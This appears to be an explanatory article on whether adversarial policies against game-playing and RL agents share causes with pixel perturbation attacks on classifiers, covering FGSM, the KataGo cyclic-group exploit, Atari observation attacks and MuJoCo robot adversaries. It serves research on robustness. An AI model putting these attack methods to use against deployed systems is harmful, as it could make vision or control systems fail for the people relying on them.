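# Do exploits of game-playing and reinforcement learning agents have the same causes as perturbation attacks on classifiers?

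## Two kinds of attack, and what a shared cause would mean

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine learning system fail by controlling the situation it has to handle. Much of the research on such attacks concerns image classifiers, which assign a label such as "panda" or "stop sign" to a picture. Later work extended the idea to agents, programs that act in a series of steps, such as board game engines and controllers for simulated robots. Both kinds of system fail under attack even when they perform very well in ordinary use, but it is less clear whether they fail for the same reason. If they do, a defence that works for classifiers has a fair chance of working for agents; otherwise, years of research on images may be of little use for making agents reliable.

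*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known example of the failure in classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with high confidence.

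The failure in agents looks quite different. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available engine for the board game Go. The opponent won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo plays better than any human, but human amateurs beat it. The opponent changed KataGo's input only by playing legal moves, and KataGo itself placed about half the stones on the board.

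### The perturbation attack

The panda photograph is an example of a perturbation attack: a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a model err, while the correct answer stays the same. Let x be the input (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and y the correct label. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker looks for a change d that solves this problem:

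maximise L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker is allowed. Several norms are in use. The max norm (written l∞) is the largest change to any single pixel, the l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the l0 norm is the number of pixels that differ.

The problem is very hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so attackers approximate the solution. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a one-step method, the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, it computes whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss, and then it moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Stronger attacks repeat such steps many times.

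Researchers usually report the classifier's error rate on test examples altered in this way. This rate depends on the attack as much as on the classifier, because a weak search for d makes a model look safer than it is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that stronger attacks had shown to be less robust than originally reported.

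The limit ε was originally meant to ensure that an altered image keeps its correct label, though people often take it to mean that the change must be invisible. A researcher testing a classifier on new inputs needs to know the right answer for each one, and asking people to label millions of altered images is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the researcher can assume that the altered image has the same label as the original. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on the state of the field, recommended making ε as large as possible without changing the class, so that the test covers as much of the input space as it can.

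### The adversarial policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as the positions of its own and its opponent's limbs, or of the stones on a board. It then takes an action and sometimes receives a reward, such as for winning. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

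An attacker can also run a perturbation attack on an agent by altering its observations directly. OpenAI's *Attacking Machine Learning With Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an agent for the video game Pong that moves its paddle down when it should go up, because the screen image has been changed too subtly for a person to notice. The panda and Go attacks therefore differ in both the target (a classifier or an agent) and the attacker's method (editing the input or only playing the game). Experiments that change one of these at a time are especially useful for finding causes.

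Most people who might attack a real agent cannot edit its input. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to the car's camera image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether such an attacker could still succeed. They introduced the adversarial policy, an opponent trained only to beat one fixed agent, the victim, while following the ordinary rules of their shared environment. Wang and colleagues later applied this attack to Go.

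Gleave and colleagues started from a two-player Markov game, a standard mathematical model of two agents acting in one world:

M = (S, (A_α, A_v), T, (R_α, R_v))

S is the set of possible states of the world. A_α and A_v are the sets of actions available to the adversary and the victim. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions, and R_α and R_v are the two players' rewards. The games studied are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

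Now suppose that the victim's policy π_v never changes. Whenever the world is in state s, the victim's action is simply a random draw from π_v(· | s). From the adversary's side, the victim has become part of the environment, on a par with gravity or friction. The game shrinks to a one-player problem M_α = (S, A_α, T_α, R′_α), in which

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v) and R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_v, s′), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s)

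This is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. The adversary must find a policy that maximises its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Even if it knows every rule of the game, it does not know T_α, because T_α also depends on the victim's behaviour, so it has to learn by playing.

Assuming a frozen victim is often realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training does not introduce new faults. The attacker also needs little inside knowledge. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversary access only to the victim's actions. In the Go attack described in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the attacker could show KataGo a board and receive its response, but had no access to the network's weights,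 the numbers learned in training.

Written this way, the two attacks look alike. Each searches for the worst case against a fixed function, and a perturbation attack can be seen as a one-move game. They differ in how the attacker is limited. A perturbation attack must stay within a distance ε of a starting input, while an adversarial policy has no starting input and no such limit, and is bound only by the rules of the game. Over hundreds of moves, it can lead the victim into a position unlike any the victim has encountered.

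In both cases, the search for an attack gives one-sided information. An agent's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than it would if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute this for a game the size of Go, which has around 10^172 possible states by the estimate that Wang and colleagues cite. A successful adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. A failed search could mean either that the agent is sound or that the search was poor, the same problem that undermined those 18 defences.

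In games, unlike in classification, an opponent that beats the victim might just be a better player, which would not count as an exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for non-transitivity, a pattern in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs by a wide margin, and human amateurs beat the adversary. They also tracked how much computation the adversary used, since anyone could produce an opponent that beats KataGo by training a copy of it for longer.

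### How a Go engine chooses a move

KataGo's training follows a method that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced with AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go. It learns by self-play, training on games against copies or past versions of itself. The Go result is surprising because self-play already pits the agent against an opponent that is trying to win, so one might expect it to remove weaknesses during training.

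The recipe combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in the board and the recent moves, and has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

The search, Monte-Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition begins at the current position and walks down the tree. When the engine is the player to move at position x, the walk goes to the next position c with the highest value of

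V(c) + k · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the value head's average estimate over all positions in the tree from c downwards. P(c) is the probability the policy head gives the move leading to c. S counts the positions in the tree from a given point downwards, and k is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, while the second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has barely examined. When it is the opponent's turn, the walk uses a matching formula to choose the position that looks worst for the engine.

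When the walk leaves the existing tree, the search adds the new position and the network evaluates it. Once the budget runs out, the engine picks its move at random, with odds that strongly favour the moves it examined most. The usual measure of search effort is visits, the number of positions examined before a move. An engine with no search plays directly from the policy head.

During training, the policy head learns to predict the result of the search, and the value head learns to predict who wins the self-play game. Search normally chooses better moves than the policy head alone, so each round of training pushes the network toward slightly stronger play. Both heads learn only from positions that self-play produces.

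### The Go that later sections need

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and an empty point next to a group is called a liberty. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group then comes off the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

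A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning that it is permanently safe from capture. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in either one has no liberty of its own and captures nothing. A dead group is one that its owner can no longer save, even though its stones are still on the board. Experienced players usually recognise dead groups long before they are captured, and at the end of a game they agree which stones are dead and remove them. Wang and colleagues ran their matches under a computer ruleset that scores the board automatically, without any such agreement, so stones that people would treat as dead can keep the area around them from counting as territory.

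A cyclic group is a connected group that forms a closed loop. Like any other group, it lives if it has two eyes and dies if it loses all its liberties. But the relevant liberties may lie far apart along the loop, so judging the group correctly requires combining information from distant parts of the board. The most successful exploit against KataGo involves cyclic groups.

### What counts as an adversarial example

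Researchers have used the term "adversarial example" in two senses. It originally meant a natural input altered by a small perturbation to fool a model. OpenAI's 2017 post, with Goodfellow as first author, defined it much more broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err.

Goodfellow, who helped coin the term, defended the broad definition in his 2018 lecture but conceded that the field has no agreed one. One of his examples is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He altered no pixels, but he counted the picture because he had deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. He also argued that errors should be judged against the correct answer rather than human opinion, since people make mistakes too. This standard suits Go, where the rules determine the winner and the engine judges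 most positions better than any person can.

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued on security grounds that research should not be confined to small changes. They classified attackers by how much freedom they would have in practice. At one end, the attacker must keep a given input indistinguishable from the original. At the other, the attacker can submit any input. In between, some attackers must preserve certain content, such as a pirate whose copy of a boxing match has to remain watchable, and others only need to avoid looking suspicious.

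"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling case of a real product or service where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The norms used to measure the size of a change are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a large change by any of the usual norms but is hardly visible.

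Their other objection is more relevant to causes. They tested the best-defended classifier then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its designers had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of each image, by any amount, and left the digit easy to read. The classifier got none of the altered images right. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, and typically found an error within six attempts. So the training had protected the classifier against the particular changes it prepared for, but had not taught it to read digits more as humans do, as some people had assumed.

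Not every author fully accepted the argument. Goodfellow added a note that work on small perturbations is useful basic research even if no attacker ever behaves that way, and in his lecture he calls the small-perturbation setting a toy game with clear rules, worth studying because it is so hard to win. Gilmer and colleagues limited their criticism to papers that claim a security benefit.

The narrow definition is more useful for studying causes. It covers cases where a model's answer flips though the input barely moves and the correct answer stays the same, which points to something specific about the function the network has learned. The broad definition includes those cases along with spam, the apple in the bag and the positions that defeat KataGo. Gleave and colleagues reasonably adopt it because it lets an observation count as adversarial when it arises from ordinary play. But it classifies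 inputs by the attacker's intention, so two inputs can both qualify even if the networks that mishandle them have nothing in common. The fact that both kinds of attack fit the broad definition therefore doesn't show that they share a cause.

### Same description, same mechanism, same cure

Anyone who claims that the two failures are "the same" could mean at least three different things.

The weakest claim is that the two kinds of attack fit the same description. This is true, since in each case an attacker optimises against a fixed model and finds errors that ordinary testing missed. Gilmer and colleagues note that the description applies well beyond neural networks, including to hand-written classification rules and to people, who fall for camouflage and disguises. They connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once someone makes it a target.

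A stronger claim is that the same mechanism produces both failures. This needs a cause precise enough to be absent in one case and present in the other. "The network is imperfect" does not qualify. Three candidates do:

- Input sensitivity, the degree to which a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. A highly sensitive network gives an attacker many small changes that add up to a large effect.
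- A wrong rule, which gives the right answer on the training data and fails elsewhere. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data and collapses on unusual points.
- A gap in training coverage, meaning that the training data hardly represented some part of the space of possible situations. Inputs from such a gap are out-of-distribution, that is, unlike the data the model trained on.

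These causes can occur together. A wrong rule often survives training because a gap in coverage leaves no data to contradict it. It is useful to ask which cause an experiment can remove, and whether the failure then goes away.

The last claim is that the same defense works against both kinds of attack. This claim matters most in practice, but it does not follow from a shared mechanism, since two networks might both fail because of gaps in their training data and still need entirely different data. A shared defense would not prove a shared mechanism either, because adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks against itself to learn to resist them, can reduce errors of almost any origin.

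### Tests that could tell the causes apart

Several kinds of experiment bear on the choice between one cause and several, though none of them is decisive alone.

- Vary the input dimension, the number of separate values in the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed why this should matter for a simple linear model: if each of n inputs shifts by at most ε, the combined effect on the output can grow in proportion to n. If adversarial policies also do better when they control more of what the victim observes, that counts towards input sensitivity. Gleave and colleagues tried this with simulated robots.
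- Measure the size of the change. A perturbation attack is small by construction, but an adversarial policy may succeed only by taking the victim far from familiar situations, which would suggest a coverage problem. Go requires some care here. One stone can take a group's last liberty, so two boards that differ at a single point may have opposite correct evaluations, and a small change does not guarantee the same answer as it does for images.
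- Add training data of the kind that causes the failure. If the cause is a gap in coverage, a good sample of the missing situations should fix the whole family of errors. If new attacks of the same kind keep appearing next to the ones in the data, something else is probably at work. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested defences of this sort on Go engines.
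- Change the architecture, the internal layout of the network. Perturbations often fool classifiers with different architectures, which suggests that they do not depend on the details of any one design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds its evaluation up from small neighbourhoods of the board, and one could suspect that this design handles long loops badly. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the Go research, lists a switch to a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image more directly, among the defences its researchers tried.
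- Give the agent more search. Isolated errors by the value head should matter less once the engine averages over thousands of positions. A mistake that the network makes on every position of a certain type will survive the averaging, at least until the search looks far enough ahead to reach the capture itself. A plain classifier does no search, so this test can explain how an agent fails without showing directly whether a classifier fails in the same way.
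- Apply a cure for one attack to the other. A network that has learned to ignore small perturbations could face an adversarial policy, and a network that has trained against adversarial policies could face small perturbations.

The last test seems the most direct, but a negative result would be only weak evidence that the causes are separate. The MNIST defence did not carry over from one way of altering a digit to another, even on the same classifier. If a defence against small perturbations fails against an adversarial policy, the two attacks may have separate causes, or the defence may have been too narrow to address a shared one. A positive result would be more informative, provided the agent had not just become a stronger player in general.

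## Sensitivity to small input changes in classifiers and RL policies

Of the three candidate causes, input sensitivity has been studied the longest, but researchers still disagree about where it comes from. Some explanations concern only how neural networks compute, so they should hold for any network, including the policy of an agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Others depend on the training data, so they may not apply to policies, which learn from very different data than classifiers do.

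### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations of adversarial examples supposed that deep networks were too irregular, with outputs that jump about between training points. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

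If an attacker may shift every input by at most ε, the best attack raises inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, each by ε, so that all n terms push the output the same way. The output then shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight.

If each weight has size 0.01 and a crafted change moves each input by 0.01, the output moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0 with 10,000 inputs, as in a 100-by-100 grey image. With 100 inputs it moves by only 0.01. Random noise of the same size moves the output much less because its effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs the typical shift is about 0.01, so the crafted change is a hundred times as effective as noise. For 100 inputs it is only ten times as effective.

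Neural networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them largely from near-linear parts, which are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method exploits this by treating the network as exactly linear around the given input and changing that input in a single step. If networks were highly irregular, such a crude attack should often fail. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The deeper network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%.

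The linear account also offers a reason for transfer, where an attack built against one model works unchanged on another. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one set of weights lines up with the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested attacks built against the deeper network on two other classifiers. When the linear classifier and the deeper network both made a mistake, they picked the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear type of model, which responds only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers conceded that linear behaviour does not explain every error the models share.

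A later test counts against a strict version of the linear explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between them. If the explanation held literally, an image and its gradient-sign version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that they lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more borders than a line in a random direction. It concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong for the broader idea, because the slope may change little from one region to the next, and an attack only needs the effects of many small changes to the input to add up overall.

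### Errors close to every point

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) and *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2019) make another argument from dimension, which does not depend on how the network works. It rests on concentration of measure, the fact that in high-dimensional spaces, most of the space lies close to any region that is not extremely small.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and a classifier gets one in a thousand wrong. The errors are farthest from the remaining points when they all lie in a single round cap. Even then, a typical point is only about 0.31 away from the cap in 100 dimensions, and about 0.031 away in 10,000 dimensions. A classifier with a low error rate can therefore have an error close to nearly every input, no matter how it arrives at its answers.

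Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the figures do not apply to them directly. The argument also gives a limit on robustness but does not explain why ordinary networks are so much less robust than they could be. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary classifier got 0.7% of attacked images right, while the same architecture got 61.6% right after adversarial training. Both had the same input dimension, so dimension cannot explain the difference.

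### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the problem to the data. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

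average of [ min over d of y · f(x + d) ] > 0

Some features are useful but not robust, meaning that they predict the label well on ordinary images but a tiny change to the image reverses them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features, such as the shape of an ear, over fragile ones that people cannot perceive.

Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked as cats, for example. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

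The new classifier got 63.3% right when the target classes were random, against 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally. It still got 43.7% when every class had a fixed wrong target, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier must therefore have learned patterns from the perturbations that also help to recognise real photographs. A companion experiment used training images rebuilt to keep only the features that an adversarially trained classifier used. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with substantial resistance to attack, so part of the vulnerability comes from the data and not from the training method.

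This gives a second explanation of transfer, in which separate networks learn the same fragile patterns because those patterns are in the data. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that it covers every adversarial example. They noted that Preetum Nakkiran had built perturbations from which a new classifier learns nothing useful.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common those other cases are. They repeated the relabelling experiment, getting 62.0% and 33.4% compared with 63.3% and 43.7% in the original, and then trained four copies of a classifier from different random starting points. An attack on the classifier that also shifts the copies' outputs has probably changed a pattern in the data, while one that barely affects them exploits a flaw in one particular network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks had little effect on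 the copies when each pixel could change by at most 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255.

The two kinds of attack also behave differently. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in ordinary training to attacks they had designed not to transfer. About 86% of the images went back to their correct label, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks. Bugs sit in narrow dips of the loss, where a slight shift removes the effect. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights move slightly, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from about 40% to 16%. It did not change how large a perturbation an attacker needs to manipulate patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues conclude that there are "at least two distinct weaknesses" in classifiers alone, so asking whether agents and classifiers share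 a cause requires specifying which classifier weakness is meant.

### Features packed into too few dimensions

Recent work on the inner workings of networks adds another explanation, superposition. A network often has to keep track of more features than it has dimensions to store them in, so it stores them as directions that are not at right angles to each other. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then reading out feature j gives

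aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, chosen so that their interference pushes feature j in the same direction. These small effects add up as they did in the linear example, but across stored features instead of pixels.

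In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a small artificial task. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and a two-layer linear network must pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input through a narrow middle layer. This rule is exact, so the correct answer is known even after an attack. A standard search found attacks that pointed in nearly the directions the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random directions scored about 0). When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

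That null result also limits the linear account, because the network tested was entirely linear. Linearity lets small changes add up, but they cause errors only if the network responds to things that the right answer does not depend on.

Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the training data left networks free to arrange their features differently, and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with a narrow layer added before the output. When this layer had only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, an attack's predicted side effects on the other classes correlated at 0.89 with the actual ones. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without the narrow layer, the correlation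 rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, compressed their representations. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In a toy network that stores 100 features in 20 units, they found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, worked better on robust versions of the classifier, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. Images altered by a multi-step attack also activated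 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet adjust superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness, so they cannot say how much of the vulnerability it explains.

### The same attack on policies that read images

All of these experiments were on classifiers or toy networks, and there was reason to doubt that the results would extend to policies. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. A classifier learns from a fixed set of images, whereas an agent gathers its own training data by acting. Two agents that start from different random weights visit different situations and might learn quite different features, so attacks might work less well on some agents and might not transfer between them.

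Huang and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) using three learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). Each policy took in the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1, for a total of 28,224 inputs. They trained five policies for each combination of game and algorithm, kept up to three of the best, and averaged each result over ten plays.

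Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method almost unchanged. A game frame has no correct label, so they assumed that the policy plays well, treated the action it rated highest as correct, and changed the frame to push the policy away from that action. They changed only the network's input and not the game itself, so the best action certainly stayed the same. In image classification, it is only an assumption that an altered image keeps its correct label.

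A change of 0.001 per input cut the agents' scores by half or more in many cases. That is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so saving the frame as an ordinary image file would erase the change. An attacker could not deliver it through a screen or camera and would have to alter the network's input directly. The attack worked on all three algorithms, though DQN policies were generally the most vulnerable.

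Huang and colleagues also let the attacker distribute the same total change unevenly across the inputs. With 28,224 inputs and 0.001 for each, the total is enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white. Concentrating it on the few most influential pixels did more damage than spreading it thinly, which fits the linear account, since a given change has the most effect where the weights are largest. In Pong, this attack drew a fake ball below the real one. A person could see the fake ball and might well be misled by it, so it is a less clear case of the weakness behind the panda photograph.

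Attacks built against one policy also worked against another trained with the same algorithm and, for most games, against policies trained with a different algorithm. They were weaker against a new policy, and weaker still if its algorithm also differed. This partial loss resembles what Crawford and colleagues found in classifiers, where some attacks use patterns that all the networks have learned and others use quirks of a single network. Nobody has run their test on these policies, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

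### Crafted changes against random noise

A policy that fails under tiny crafted changes might be fragile in general, in which case it would also fail under random noise. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested this with a single A3C agent playing Pong from 42 by 42 pixel frames. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on its play, while noise of 0.05 or more seriously harmed it. Gradient-sign changes succeeded at far lower levels (Kos and Song tested 0.001 and 0.005). The paper describes the advantage over random noise as an order of magnitude in one place and as orders of magnitude in another.

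The linear account predicts a gap of roughly this size. With 1,764 inputs, coordinated changes should have about 42 times the effect of changes in random directions, 42 being the square root of 1,764. The comparison is loose, because Kos and Song tested only a few levels and their noise only brightened pixels. Still, such a gap is hard to explain unless the policy, like classifiers, is far more sensitive in some directions than in others.

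They also found that the sensitive directions persist across frames. Computing a perturbation on every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. Goodfellow and colleagues had observed something similar in classifiers, where the direction of a change matters more than the particular image, and one perturbation can work on many images. Korkmaz reported in 2022 that adversarial directions are shared across environments, which would extend the pattern beyond consecutive frames of one game.

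One result from Kos and Song fits the linear picture less well. They changed a single frame by varying amounts along the attack direction and a random direction, and mapped which action the policy chose at each point. A nearly linear policy should give a few broad areas, but the map was fragmented, even after they merged actions that have the same effect in Pong. The test covered only one frame of one game, and some of the fragmentation may come from the method, since an A3C policy samples its actions and each point shows the most common of only seven draws.

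### Choosing when to strike

An image classifier's error on one image has no effect on later ones, but an agent's errors can compound because each action helps determine the situation it faces next. In Pong, one badly timed wrong move loses the point, but many wrong moves do no harm because the ball is still far away and the agent has time to recover. When Kos and Song perturbed only every tenth frame, the attack was not particularly effective.

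They then perturbed a frame only when the agent's value function, which estimates how much reward is coming, was above a threshold. In Pong, a high estimate tends to mean that the agent is close to scoring. This attack altered about 120 frames per game, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and was much more effective. An attacker without access to a value function would have to estimate one.

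An attacker must choose which actions to induce as well as when to attack. Pushing the agent away from its preferred action at every step does not always produce the worst result. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent moves through a grid towards a reward. The best route and the route to a penalty both pass through the same square and leave it by the same exit. An attacker who always prevents the preferred action will block that exit, and so keep the agent away from the penalty.

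Zhang and colleagues had already provided a general model of the problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The true state s evolves as usual, but the attacker replaces the agent's observation with a nearby state s̄, drawn from a distribution g. The agent then acts according to

π_g(a | s) = Σ g(s̄ | s) π(a | s̄), summed over the possible observations s̄

and the attacker looks for the g that gives the agent the lowest total reward over time. Because π is fixed, the attacker can learn by trial and error, just as an adversarial policy does. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to produce the perturbations. According to Qiaoben and colleagues, it outperformed step-by-step attacks on simulated robots but becomes inefficient on Atari, where an observation has more than 6,000 values.

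Their own attack first trains a separate "deceptive" policy to get the lowest possible reward, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy. They report that this lowered the victim's score more than earlier attacks did in the vast majority of the Atari and robot environments they tried, and to nearly the lowest possible score in several Atari games. The attack resembles an adversarial policy in its planning, because it looks for a whole course of play that ends badly for the victim. But the individual errors are still ordinary perturbation errors, each caused by a small edit to one observation.

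### How much the two share when the attacker can edit the input

For attackers with direct access to the input, the evidence for a common mechanism is fairly strong. The same one-step method defeats both classifiers and policies with changes too small for a person to notice. In both, crafted changes do far more harm than noise, and attacks transfer between separately trained networks. It would be surprising if unrelated weaknesses produced all of this. The Atari policies also resemble image classifiers in design, since they are convolutional networks that use an image to choose among a few options. They use no search, and acting over many steps affects how much damage an error causes more than why the error occurs.

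The evidence for any particular common mechanism is much weaker. Nobody in these studies trained a new policy on perturbed frames to see whether the perturbations contain useful patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues did for photographs, and the superposition experiments did not involve agents. The fragile-feature account needs the most care when extended from classifiers to policies, because a classifier's fragile features predict labels in a fixed dataset, while a policy's would have to predict reward in situations that its own behaviour helped to select. Transfer between algorithms suggests that such features exist, but similar weights or similar storage of features could also produce it.

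The Atari experiments also did not isolate the effect of input dimension. Huang and colleagues' agents took 28,224 inputs and Kos and Song's took 1,764, but the agents differed in other ways too, and neither team varied only the number of inputs. Gleave and colleagues came closer to such a test with their simulated robots.

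## Opponents that defeat simulated robots by confusing them

An attacker who cannot edit an agent's input can still influence it by moving around where the agent can see. Gleave and colleagues tested how much damage this can do in two-player contests between simulated robots. Their several follow-up experiments on why the victims lost help show how closely an adversarial policy resembles a perturbation attack in the way it works.

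### Four games between simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues took their games from a set that Bansal and colleagues published in 2018. All of the games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between two humanoids. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the goalposts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it stays near the goal.
- You Shall Not Pass sets a humanoid runner against a humanoid blocker. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and the blocker wins if it does not.
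- Sumo Humans puts two humanoids in a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the players have four-legged "ant" bodies.

Each robot receives a list of numbers instead of camera images. The numbers give the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. An attacker that never touches the victim can change only the numbers that give the attacker's joint positions, and only by moving its own body.

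The victims were policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an adversary against each victim for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so the training did not directly encourage it to confuse its opponent.

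### How the adversaries win

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary plays the blocker and wins 86% of games, while the blocker trained by self-play wins 47%. The adversary never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without touching it. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stands up either, and it wins without playing as a goalkeeper normally would.

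In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary cannot win by lying down. Instead, it kneels in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary self-play opponents did. To allow attacks without contact, Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule so that a player that fell before its opponent touched it lost instead of drawing. Kneeling is a sensible way to play a game about staying upright, so Sumo Humans is weaker evidence of confusion than the other two games.

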